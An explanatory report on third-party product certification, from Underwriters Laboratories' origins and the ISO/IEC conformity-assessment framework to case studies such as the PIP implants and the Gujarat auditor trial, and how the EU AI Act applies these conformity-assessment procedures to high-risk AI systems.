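# Third-party certification and the Underwriters Laboratories model for AI

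## How Underwriters Laboratories began and how certification works

In third-party certification, an independent body checks a product, service or organisation against stated requirements and, if it meets them, issues a formal statement saying so. Certification is one form of conformity assessment, which covers every way of showing that something meets specified requirements, including the maker's own tests. The best-known certifier in the United States is UL, formerly Underwriters Laboratories, whose circled initials appear on lamps, extension cords and kitchen appliances. Third-party certification developed more than a century ago for electrical wiring and fire doors, and lawmakers have begun to apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). The European Union's AI Act requires outside assessment of some AI systems, and several US states have passed or debated laws on independent AI auditors.

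### An insurers' laboratory

William Henry Merrill studied electrical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, graduated in 1889, and became an electrical inspector for the Boston Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of fire insurers. He proposed that the board test electrical equipment before it went on sale, but the board turned him down. According to UL's *Engineering Progress* (2019), a company history, fire insurers had considered refusing to cover the grounds of the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, where builders had run miles of new wiring close to façades of jute and plaster. Local insurers' associations brought Merrill in to inspect the wiring, exhibits and fire alarms, and they issued the policies partly because of his inspections.

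In 1894 Merrill opened the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau on the third floor of a Chicago fire patrol station, above the stables, with $350 worth of equipment. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* names two regional insurers' organisations as his backers. The company history adds some makers of electrical equipment, who had asked Merrill how to confirm that their products were safe. The first report, which he signed on 24 March 1894, covered an asbestos paper that its maker sold as fireproof, non-absorbent insulation. Merrill agreed that the paper was fireproof but rejected it as a non-absorbent or insulating material.

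The National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' national association, soon began to contribute, and in 1895 the bureau completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000, or $40 a test. Merrill incorporated it as Underwriters' Laboratories in 1901. Two years later it published its first safety standard, for tin-clad fire doors (UL Standards & Engagement, *Working for a Safer World, Building on 120 Years of Progress*, 2023). UL introduced a label certifying individual products in 1906, and by 1922 it was issuing fifty million labels a month. Those figures come from Brearley's *A Symbol of Safety* (1923), which describes the early procedure in detail but needs some care, since UL held the copyright and Merrill wrote the introduction.

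### Why the arrangement worked

Fire insurers paid when a building burned, so passing an unsafe product could cost them money. Brearley wrote that the companies set up the laboratory "for purposes of pure self-interest". They also needed accurate results to set premiums that would cover their losses without overcharging customers. Overly strict rules, however, could reduce their income. In March 1896, a meeting in New York began work on a single national wiring code. *125 and Counting* (Earley, 2021) quotes a warning from the meeting's minutes that nobody would pay premiums if nobody built shops and installed wiring, and that over-cautious rules in London had already stifled the business there.

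The insurers also supplied the inspectors who could act on a laboratory's opinion. Earley notes that most electrical inspectors of the time worked for insurers and that government inspectors were rare. Five incompatible wiring codes were in use across the country. Merrill attended the 1896 meeting, and the National Board of Fire Underwriters published the first edition of its *National Electrical Code* in 1897. The code called for "approved" devices at many points and left some of the approvals to the local inspection department.

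A supplement to the 1899 edition of the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* listed approved fittings, and the insurers planned to revise it every quarter. Wiremen were not to use unlisted fittings without special approval. The Factory Mutual Fire Insurance Companies, which insured mills, gave their members nearly the same instruction that year. Neither passage mentions Merrill's laboratory. The demand for listed equipment therefore dates from 1899 at the latest, but the demand for UL's own label must have come after 1906. By 1923, Brearley wrote, electrical contractors knew that both the municipal inspector and the insurance inspector would look for the label.

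A UL listing also affected what dealers would pay. At a Brooklyn auction early in 1922, a case of electrical receptacles sold for ten dollars a hundred after the auctioneer called them approved. When the buyer discovered that they were not on UL's list, the auctioneer had to put the case up again, and the best bid was four dollars. Inspectors still check installations against the electrical code and product listings from recognised laboratories such as UL, according to *National electric code*, a guide from IEEE, the engineers' professional association.

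UL separated its finances from the National Board in 1917 and then lived on fees from the manufacturers whose products it judged. It had some protection against the temptation to pass products too easily. Manufacturers paid whether they passed or failed, and only about half of the products passed. Councils of outside experts, many of them prominent insurance underwriters, had to approve the engineers' findings. Brearley tells of a manufacturer who gave four engineers a thousand-dollar watch each after his device passed. The engineers handed the watches in, and the president of UL returned them to him. All of this comes from UL's own histories, which are naturally flattering. Even without the anecdotes, it is plausible that UL had an incentive to be strict, because insurers and inspectors had no reason to honour a label that was too easy to get.

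UL now consists of three organisations. UL Research Institutes, a nonprofit, does safety research and is the parent of the group. UL Standards & Engagement, also a nonprofit, writes the standards and keeps a library of more than 1,700 standards and other documents. UL Solutions tests and certifies products for paying clients. Insurers once paid for the testing business as a cost of their own trade. It became a for-profit company in 2012, and the three organisations took their present names in 2022. UL Solutions sold shares to the public in April 2024, but the nonprofits kept control.

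### Parties, certification and accreditation

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define the field's vocabulary in a series of standards that starts with ISO/IEC 17000. The first party makes or supplies whatever is being assessed, the second party buys or uses it, and a third party is independent of both. A maker's own statement that its product conforms is a self-declaration, also called a supplier's declaration of conformity. Certification is a third party's formal statement that requirements are met.

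By these definitions, Merrill's bureau was a hybrid of a second and a third party. In comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), UL (2018) extended the definition of a second party to anyone "with a need for assurance that specified requirements are fulfilled". That includes the fire insurers the bureau worked for. Its tests were trustworthy because the insurers had a large stake in the results, and that stake happened to favour accuracy. After 1917, UL was more clearly a third party, but the same change cost it some of that direct stake.

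Accreditation sits one level up. An accreditation body confirms that a laboratory or a certifier is competent and impartial for a particular kind of work, and it approves no products. UL pressed this point on NIST, whose draft had spoken of accrediting certification programmes as well as the organisations that run them. Accreditation bodies also undergo checks by their peers. Separate standards in the series govern each kind of organisation:

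| Standard | Organisations it governs | Their part in the case of an electric kettle |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | Confirm that the laboratory and the certifier are competent |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Examine the kettle's construction or visit the factory |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that audit and certify management systems | Audit the manufacturer's procedures |
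| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Run the electrical and heating tests |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes and services | Decide on the certificate and license the mark |

### From sample to certificate

Suppose a manufacturer wants a certification mark for a new electric kettle. ISO/IEC 17000 divides the certification process into selection, determination, review, decision and attestation, and surveillance.

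During selection, the certifier and the manufacturer agree which safety standard applies and which models the certificate will cover, and the laboratory works out how many samples it needs. UL did much the same a century ago. A manufacturer filed a description of the device, and UL replied with how many samples to send and in what sizes.

In the determination stage, engineers gather evidence by comparing the kettle's construction with the standard and then testing it. They might boil it dry to check the cut-out, measure the temperature of the handle, operate the switch several thousand times, and apply a voltage well above that of the mains to see whether the insulation holds. The voltage test is old. Brearley described UL's engineers using it on domestic water heaters, because failed insulation can make the metal frame live and shock anyone who touches it. At this stage, the manufacturer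 has only a test report. UL explained to NIST that a test or inspection develops information about the product but does not include a statement that the product conforms.

A reviewer then checks the file to confirm that the laboratory tested the right model against the right edition of the standard and skipped nothing. The certifier uses this review to decide whether the kettle has met the requirements. ISO/IEC 17065 bars the people who did the testing from both the review and the decision, a separation that UL's councils once provided. The certifier then makes a formal statement, called an attestation, by issuing a certificate, usually with permission to print its mark on the kettle.

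Initially, a certificate is based on tests of a few samples. Surveillance then checks whether the products sold in shops match those samples. Inspectors return to the factory, compare current production with the certification file, and may take units away for retesting. Under UL's label service in the 1920s, the inspector used a handbook written for that specific product, and some visits were unannounced. The manufacturer had to consult UL before altering the device, even to improve it, or moving production to another factory. Some certification programmes omit surveillance, so their certificates are weaker evidence about current production.

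### Certifying a product and certifying a management system

A certificate for a management system looks much like a certificate for a product, but it covers the company's procedures. A quality management system is an organisation's documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. An auditor visits the kettle company, interviews staff, samples the records, and judges whether the procedures meet a standard such as ISO 9001 and whether people follow them. The audit does not test the kettle's design against a safety standard, so a company with a valid ISO 9001 certificate could consistently make kettles whose handles burn users. For this reason, ISO/IEC 17021-1 prohibits companies from putting a management-system mark on their products or packaging.

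Product certification and management-system certification overlap in practice. A product certifier may look at the factory's quality system as part of its evidence, since good procedures make it more likely that later kettles will resemble the first. But its final statement is about a model of kettle, while a management-system certifier's is about how a company is run.

### What a certificate can promise

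Even a product certificate does not guarantee compliance. When NIST circulated a revision of *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, its introduction to the subject for federal agencies, UL objected that the draft wrongly implied such a guarantee. UL said that assessment "provides assurance by creating an incentive to fulfill requirements", and asked NIST to change "ensuring" to "assuring". Certifiers have their own reasons to disclaim guarantees; in Merrill's day, an official of the National Board worried about lawsuits over wire, hose and acetylene equipment. But UL was right about how certification works. The laboratory examines only samples, and inspectors visit only occasionally. For the units nobody checks, certification relies on the maker's fear of losing the mark and the sales that depend on it.

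Brearley stressed that UL's labels certified that a product met an adequate minimum standard, which manufacturers were free to exceed. A mark therefore does not rank products by quality.

It seems a product must meet four conditions before a test of a few samples can support a certificate for a whole production run. These conditions are this report's inference from the steps above, and ISO/IEC 17000 does not list them.

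The product needs a defined use. In one of Brearley's examples, a switch may be suitable for a lighting circuit but not for controlling a motor, so calling it safe without specifying the use would mean little. UL's engineers also tested beyond normal use, in what they called "worst treatment" tests, but they still had to think of the bad treatment in advance. That is feasible for a kettle because people mistreat kettles in fairly few ways, such as overfilling them, dropping them or boiling them dry.

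The requirement also has to be measurable. UL's standard for armoured electric cable defined "strong enough" as withstanding a pull of 150 pounds for one minute without the armour opening at any point. Choosing such a number requires knowing how a product does harm, and the certificate covers only the harms that somebody thought to measure. Asbestos, for example, did well in fire tests, which could not have revealed the danger of inhaling it. UL acknowledges that its work and that of other fire experts helped to make the material popular in houses and schools long before that danger was common knowledge.

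Different laboratories must also be able to repeat the test and get the same result. In the 1890s, generators for acetylene, a gas used for lighting and welding, tended to explode, and insurers' experts in Chicago, Boston and Atlanta studied them. Their reports conflicted, and the National Board concentrated the testing in Chicago. UL's later standards specified the test apparatus and method as well as the limit. According to UL Research Institutes, the furnace temperatures that UL and its partners used in a study of building columns, published in 1919, became a standard curve that fire laboratories still follow.

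Testing a sample kettle helps buyers only if the kettles on sale match it and stay that way. Brearley describes a manufacturer with twelve plants in the label service who thought UL's visits were unnecessary because his own instructions were stricter than UL's. UL's inspectors found that plants were ignoring those instructions and that none of his own inspectors was rejecting defective goods. Fixing everything took three years. Kettles can also stop matching the sample after they are sold, because their seals age and their switches wear out. Endurance tests try to anticipate this wear, but a kettle's design doesn't change after it leaves the factory.

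## Independent certification and the manufacturer's word in product safety

The fire insurers who backed Merrill could refuse to accept unlisted devices but had no power to outlaw them. Governments later wrote conformity assessment into law. For ordinary electrical goods, American employers generally have to use equipment that an independent laboratory has certified, while in the European Union the manufacturer can usually sign its own declaration that the product conforms.

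### OSHA's laboratories

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency for workplace safety, has required approval of electrical equipment since its early days. In 1988 it created a programme of Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories, of which UL is one. To be recognized, a laboratory must show that it can test the particular kind of product and is independent of the companies that make, sell or use it. After certifying a product, the laboratory inspects each factory that makes it, typically two to four times a year. OSHA audits the laboratories annually. Recognition is "not a delegation or grant of government authority" (OSHA, 2025), so the laboratories remain private bodies.

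The rule covers only workplaces. For most regulated consumer goods, any laboratory, including the manufacturer's own, may do the required tests, according to the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission's guide *General Use Products Certification and Testing*. Children's products must be tested by a laboratory that the commission has accepted.

In 2008 the European Commission asked OSHA to accept self-declaration for low-risk electrical products, arguing that compulsory certification was a barrier to trade. OSHA invited comments, received 74, and refused. *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2010) gives OSHA's reasons. By law the agency could change its rule only on substantial evidence that the new system would give workers a high degree of protection, so the burden of proof fell on the supporters of self-declaration. Commenters agreed that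 nobody had data comparing the safety records of certified and uncertified equipment.

OSHA compared injury rates in the United States and the EU. In 2005, contact with electric current from a machine, tool, appliance or light fixture kept 0.46 of every 100,000 American private-sector workers off work for three days or more. The rate for the nearest EU category, electrical problems due to equipment failure, was 0.87. OSHA admitted that the two sets of figures used different methods and definitions and that neither counted injuries from non-conforming products, and it treated them only as a reason for caution.

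OSHA's main argument was that under self-declaration, the authorities find a bad product after it has gone on sale or hurt someone, and that manufacturers gain financially from a pass while nobody checks whether they are competent to test. OSHA accepted that self-declaration could suit cars, because a few large, well-known companies make them and recalls are very expensive, but electrical goods come from many small manufacturers, some of them abroad and hard to trace.

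OSHA also lacked the power to recall or ban products, and it estimated that policing a self-declaration system would cost about $360 million a year, compared with $1 million for the laboratory programme. That comparison excludes the fees manufacturers pay the laboratories. Certification moves much of the cost of checking from the taxpayer to the manufacturer, which is convenient for a regulator but makes the manufacturer the laboratory's customer.

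The Commission said that only one electrical product had caused a fatal accident in the EU in ten years, a steam iron that the manufacturer had modified during production after a third party tested it. OSHA doubted the claim about fatalities and replied that the iron showed why factory inspections were necessary.

### The European modules

The EU's system is based on the New Approach, which its member governments adopted in 1985. Legislators set only the essential safety requirements for a class of products, and European standards bodies work out the technical detail. Authorities presume that a product meets the law if its manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, which is one that the Commission requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. The manufacturer affixes the CE mark, which is its own claim that the product complies, even when an outside body has taken part in the assessment.

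Decision 768/2008 sets out assessment procedures, called modules, from which legislators choose for each class of product. The EU's AI Act draws on the same modules. Under Module A, the manufacturer alone assembles the technical file, controls production and signs the declaration. Under Module B, a notified body, which is an assessor designated by a member state, examines the design and usually a specimen. Module B does not cover later units, so legislators pair it with one of Modules C to F, which cover production with checks ranging from the manufacturer's own controls to outside checks on the products. Under Module G, the notified body examines a single unit, such as a one-off machine. Under Module H, it approves and audits the manufacturer's quality system for design, production and testing, and under Module H1 it also examines the design.

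OSHA described the modules as increasing in stringency from A to H, and legislators use them roughly that way. But a manufacturer that lies about its procedures could find Module H easier to pass than Module F. Under Module F the notified body checks the products, whereas under Module H, as in any management-system audit, it may never test a finished product itself.

### How often self-declared products fail

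UL told OSHA that many products failed when first submitted, from 14% of fire-protection equipment to 45% of lighting. It estimated that at least 20% of submissions would have gone on sale with faults without its review. The Commission replied that these were prototypes, which manufacturers declaring their own conformity would also test and correct. OSHA pointed out that the Commission had no data to show that manufacturers would catch as many faults as a laboratory. Settling that question requires testing goods already on sale.

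Several organisations have checked consumer products in Europe. OSHA's notice describes joint checks by national authorities on portable lamps and extension cords. The TIC Council, the trade association of testing and certification companies, ran a study of household electrical goods in 2022, which Nemko's *Product Compliance in Europe* (2023) summarises. JAHARP2020, an official EU testing campaign, covered USB chargers. The most recent figures, for barbecues, camping cookers and gas stoves, come from the European Commission's *Two-thirds of gas appliances fail EU checks* (2026).

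| Products | Source | Tested | Failed | Serious failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable lamps | OSHA | 226 | 162 (72%) on technical requirements | 74 (33%) |
| Extension cords | OSHA | 210 | About five in six | About 58% unsafe enough for a ban or recall |
| Self-declared electrical goods | Nemko | 120 | 85 (71%) | 28 (23%) |
| USB chargers | JAHARP2020 | 120 | 89 (74%) | 31 (26%) |
| Gas appliances | European Commission | 74 | 54 (73%) | 5 high or serious risk, some assessments unfinished |

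The failure rates are very similar, but none is an estimate for electrical goods in general. The authorities picked lamps partly because earlier checks had often found faults in them. OSHA wrote in one passage that nearly half of the lamps tested had serious hazards, but the true share was a third. LightingEurope (2025), an industry association, also selected products by risk when it bought lighting from online marketplaces, and all 15 that it sent for safety tests failed.

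The TIC Council's study sampled products at random from shops in seven countries, including both well-known and unknown brands. The council had an interest in the outcome, since its members sell the certification that the products lacked. Intertek (2023), a testing company, says that members carried out the study, although Nemko adds that the laboratory had no ties to the council. *Consumer Goods in the EU*, a notice from the British testing association BMTA, reports that dangerous failures had risen to 23%, from 17% in the council's first study in 2012. But because the 2022 sample contained only self-declared products, with no certified ones from the same shops for comparison, the study cannot show how many of the 28 dangerous products a certifier would have stopped.

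The gas appliance results are a reason not to assume that third-party certification would have prevented every failure. EU law requires a notified body to examine the type of any gas appliance made in series, yet 73% of the sample failed. Missing documents or markings accounted for 23 of the 54 failures. The Commission did not say how many of the other 31 appliances had been through the required examination. The notified bodies may have missed the faults, the manufacturers may have changed the product afterwards, or the sellers may have skipped the procedure.

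### Stab-Lok circuit breakers

A circuit breaker cuts the power when a wire carries too much current, before the wire overheats. Federal Pacific Electric sold its Stab-Lok breakers with UL's label from the 1950s, and builders put them into millions of American homes. Reliance Electric bought the company in 1979 and reported to the Consumer Product Safety Commission the following year that many of the breakers did not fully meet UL's requirements.

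The commission's own tests confirmed that some breakers failed UL's calibration tests, which check whether a breaker trips within a set time at a given current. In 1983 it closed the case without deciding whether the breakers were dangerous in use. It said that collecting the necessary data would have cost several million dollars out of an annual budget of $34 million. A New Jersey court later found that Federal Pacific had knowingly sold breakers whose labels indicated that it had tested them to UL standards when it had not.

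On paper, the circuit breaker was an ideal product to certify because it had a single function, a numerical limit and a repeatable test. The weakness was in production, where UL relied heavily on the manufacturer to run the routine tests between inspectors' visits. Customers could not detect the fault in ordinary use, because a breaker that will not trip works normally until there is an overload. The fear of losing the UL mark deters cheating only if someone is likely to notice, and in this case a new owner disclosed the problem after inheriting it.

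### PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made silicone breast implants that surgeons used in several hundred thousand women worldwide. Its notified body, the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, assessed PIP's quality system. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class in 2003, TÜV Rheinland also assessed the design file. Together, the two assessments were the medical-device equivalent of Module H1.

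The file described an approved medical silicone, but PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel and hid this from the auditors. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and never examined the implants or the company's business records. In March 2010, French regulators investigating a rise in ruptures inspected the factory and found the unapproved gel. PIP went into liquidation, and a French court sentenced its founder to four years in prison for fraud.

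Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that the company was not buying enough approved silicone. In February 2017, the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check a manufacturer's business records. However, if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all necessary steps to meet its obligations. The Court also held that notified bodies act to protect patients, but left national law to determine when a patient could claim damages. Schmitt lost in Germany, but in 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case brought by other women.

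Under the ruling, a notified body had to investigate once it had grounds for suspicion, but a company that prepared carefully for announced visits could keep it from finding any.

In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies visit every medical device manufacturer without notice at least once every three years, with at least two auditors, and check recently produced devices. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 made unannounced audits compulsory and required auditors to test samples, but lowered the minimum frequency to once every five years.

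The same reforms made governments stricter about which notified bodies they designated. Some bodies stopped certifying medical devices or lost part of their authority, and all those that stayed had to reapply under the new regulation. Manufacturers needed new certificates at the same time, and queues grew so long that in 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines to 2027 and 2028, citing a lack of capacity. Unannounced audits were one of several new demands on auditors' time, so they don't fully explain the delays. But if a regulator requires deeper checks without enough people to do them, old certificates stay in force for longer.

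### Who pays the assessor

PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, just as Federal Pacific hired UL. An assessor whose client can go elsewhere has a reason to be lenient, but in most industries the effect is hard to measure because nobody repeats the assessor's work. The best evidence comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial run there with the state regulator.

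Since 1996, Gujarat had required its most polluting plants to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. The rules already contained many of the safeguards that reformers tend to propose. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and risked losing their licence for a false report. Even so, plants could buy a report for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, when a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking the measurements.

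The researchers divided 473 plants at random into two groups. In the control group, nothing changed. In the treatment group, they changed four things at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
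- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to these back-checks earned more, up to 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the team also had control plants back-checked. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the back-checks found 59% over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' particulate readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

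The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both groups reported higher pollution at the plants where the central fund paid them. This makes it unlikely that the treatment group simply attracted more honest auditors.

The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator seldom used its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, against moderate offenders, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the control group also enlarge the estimate, which dropped to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings.

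Every treatment plant got the whole package, so the trial cannot show how much each part contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. An auditor with a guaranteed fee could still take a bribe if nobody checked the readings, and back-checks would do little if plants could keep choosing lenient auditors.

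Gujarat later changed its scheme in response, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). India's national audit rules of 2025 adopted only part of the design. They assign auditors at random and bar those with financial or family ties to a project, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Mongabay India notes that the rules do not mention conflicts of interest from how auditors are paid.

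Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other sectors, though they believe that the underlying conflict exists in every third-party audit market. The size of the effect probably does not transfer to product certification, because Gujarat's auditors were small firms selling a document that the regulator hardly read. A large certifier has a valuable mark to lose, and a scandal over one product can damage its business in all the others. The researchers agree that a concentrated market gives auditors better incentives, but point to recent American financial history as evidence that this is not enough. Random assignment would also cost more where an assessor needs months to learn a complicated product, so they suggest assignments longer than a year in such cases.

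The back-checks are the easiest part to copy, since a second laboratory can buy a certified kettle in a shop and repeat the test. They also address a problem that changing who pays the auditor would not. In Gujarat the auditors reported false readings, but at PIP the manufacturer deceived the auditor. An auditor assigned at random and paid from a central fund would still have visited on announced dates and seen a factory prepared for inspection. Testing the gel in an implant taken from a hospital's stock would have been much more likely to expose the fraud.

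## Certifying AI products and defined uses: the EU AI Act and private marks

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, relies on the same notified bodies, harmonised standards and CE mark that the EU uses for gas stoves and breast implants. It requires a conformity assessment only for high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it belongs to a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The listed uses include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement.

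The assessment covers a system with a stated purpose. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants has to show that the software is fit for that purpose, whatever else the language model inside it can do. The assessor therefore has a defined use to work with, as with a kettle. Finding something to measure is harder, because the Act's requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity are broad. Accuracy, for example, has to be "appropriate". The Act relies on harmonised standards to turn such words into tests.

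### Who carries out the assessment

Under Article 43 of the Act, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) assesses its own compliance for every Annex III use except biometrics. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces this procedure, called internal control, in *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act and compares its technical documentation with the requirements for high-risk systems. It also confirms that its development process and its monitoring after sale match the documentation. It then signs a declaration and affixes the CE mark, much as a manufacturer does under Module A.

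Biometric systems include those that identify people at a distance or infer their emotions. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of these systems may choose internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications, technical rules that the Commission can adopt when standards are missing. A provider needs a notified body if neither exists, if it has applied only part of a standard, or if it has not applied available common specifications. If the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or an EU institution will use the system, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

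Suppose one company sells shops a camera system that estimates from customers' faces whether they are annoyed, and another sells software that ranks job applicants. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons, so the shops could not use the camera system to monitor their staff.

| | Camera system, standards fully applied | Camera system, standards missing or partly applied | Hiring tool, with or without standards |
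|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor | The provider, or a notified body if the provider prefers | A notified body | The provider |
| Procedure | Annex VI or Annex VII | Annex VII | Annex VI |
| Assessor's view of the training data | The provider's own, under Annex VI | Full access where relevant and necessary | The provider's own |
| Audits after sale | None by a notified body under Annex VI | Periodic audits by the notified body | None by a notified body |
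| Who decides whether a change needs a new assessment | The provider, under Annex VI | The notified body | The provider |

If standards are missing, the camera company has to go to a notified body, but the hiring company still assesses itself. It has to decide what "appropriate" accuracy means and whether it has achieved it. Most of the self-declared electrical goods that the TIC Council tested in 2022 failed, even though their makers, unlike the hiring company, had numerical limits to follow.

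The rule for the camera lets the company stop using a notified body once standards arrive. Oddly, this means notified bodies will be most needed for biometric systems when they have the fewest standards to judge them by. Without a common test, two notified bodies could easily disagree about the same camera, as the insurers' experts did over acetylene generators, although a legislator could argue that outside judgement matters most when the rules are vague.

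Some providers can avoid assessment. An Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task and does not materially influence a decision. The provider makes this judgement itself, but it must document its reasons before sale and register the system in an EU database. The authorities can ask to see those reasons.

The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring tools and the other Annex III uses without new legislation. It must first consider how well internal control is preventing harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

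### What a notified body does under Annex VII

The notified body's procedure covers both the company's quality system and the technical documentation for each AI system. It closely resembles Module H1, whose medical-device equivalent TÜV Rheinland used at PIP. The steps below follow the European Commission's *Annex VII*.

The camera company applies to a notified body of its choice and declares that it has not submitted the same application to another. This stops it from running several applications at once and keeping the most favourable result, but it can still choose an assessor with a reputation for leniency, as the polluting plants in Gujarat could.

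The notified body first decides whether the company's quality management system meets Article 17 of the Act, which covers areas including design control, testing, data management and monitoring after sale. It must give reasons for its decision. It then examines the technical documentation for the camera system. Where relevant and necessary, it gets full access to the company's training, validation and testing data, remotely if suitable. The notified body could then see whose faces the company collected and who labelled them as annoyed.

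The notified body can ask for more evidence or further tests, and must carry out adequate tests itself if the company's tests do not satisfy it. This is a clearer duty to test than the one the EU Court of Justice found in the PIP case. But it arises only if something in the documentation leaves the notified body dissatisfied, so a company that submits convincing but false test results might never trigger it.

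A notified body can get access to the trained model and its parameters only as a last resort. It must make a reasoned request and show that it needs the access to assess conformity and has exhausted all other reasonable means. Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply. An assessor can learn a lot about the camera without its parameters by feeding it images and counting the errors. The restriction matters more if the errors have no obvious pattern and the assessor wants to know what the model is responding to.

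If the system conforms, the notified body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate", which identifies the system and states the conclusions and any conditions. The name is accurate because the notified body may have read about the camera's tests without running any. If the notified body refuses to issue a certificate, it must explain why in detail. If the reason is that the training data fell short, the company has to retrain the system before applying again.

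After certification, the notified body audits the company periodically to check that it still follows its approved procedures. The company must let auditors into the premises where it designs, develops and tests its systems. Annex VII sets no audit frequency and does not provide for unannounced visits, which the EU made compulsory for medical devices after the PIP breast implant scandal. The notified body may also retest the certified system during an audit, but it does not have to. For software, a retest would probably reveal more than an office visit, especially if the notified body tested the version running in a shop that day.

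### When the system changes

A provider can change an AI system every week after selling it, so the Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

When a system continues to learn while in use, its changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. If the camera company planned and documented monthly retraining on new images, within stated limits on the system's error rate, the original assessment would cover those updates. Selling the system to airports to spot nervous passengers would change its purpose and require a new assessment.

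Under Annex VII, the provider has to tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether to repeat the assessment or add a supplement to the certificate. This is looser than UL's early label service, which required consultation on every alteration, but asking a notified body to approve every software update would be impractical. Under internal control, the provider alone decides whether its update was substantial, and it must spend time and money if it decides that it was.

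Changes can also come from a supplier. If the hiring company builds its software on another firm's model, a new version of that model might rank applicants differently even if the hiring company's own code stays the same. The Act requires the two firms to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the hiring company needs to comply, but the hiring company remains responsible for the finished system.

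### AI inside regulated products

For AI in medical devices, lifts, toys and other products with their own EU safety laws, Article 43 requires the manufacturer to follow the assessment procedure in the product's law. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) tabulate which procedures those laws allow for each class of product. They work for Germany's national accreditation body but write in their own name. Their jobs might incline them to favour outside assessment, but their argument rests on the text of the laws, which anyone can check.

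Their main objection concerns which systems count as high-risk. AI in a product qualifies only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and if the law covering that product already requires a third-party assessment. Legislators mostly decided which products need one before they were considering AI. If a product has never needed an outside assessment, its manufacturer can therefore put AI in charge of a safety function without involving a notified body or meeting the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Jacobs and colleagues point out that legislators acknowledged in the Act's preamble that AI can bring risks that the older product laws do not address.

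Jacobs and colleagues worry most about custom-made medical devices. EU law puts software in its highest risk class if it informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment that could cause death or irreversible harm. But custom-made devices need no third-party assessment unless they are implants in the highest class. Custom-made diagnostic software that uses AI could therefore fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules. They think legislators probably did not intend this and call for an urgent correction.

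Jacobs and colleagues also object that many of the older procedures leave out the manufacturer's quality system. Under Module B combined with Module C, for example, a notified body never audits the company. They argue that this is not enough for AI, because a system that keeps learning can become less accurate or more biased after the examination, and an opaque system's behaviour may be hard to predict from a single round of tests. An assessor therefore needs to know how the company detects and responds to such problems.

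In 2025 the Commission proposed to add a quality-system assessment for these products, but its draft also deleted the provisions on examining the technical documentation and testing the system. Jacobs and colleagues warned that this would reverse the problem. Under Module H, a notified body could have approved the organisation without having to assess the AI.

The final law avoided that outcome. Regulation 2026/1744, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, requires an assessment of the quality system, keeps the provisions on data access, testing and model access, and adds Annex VII's periodic audits. However, these improvements apply only to high-risk products, and the regulation does not close the gap for custom-made devices. It also changes the classification rules, mostly by narrowing them. For example, AI that only improves convenience or efficiency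 no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone.

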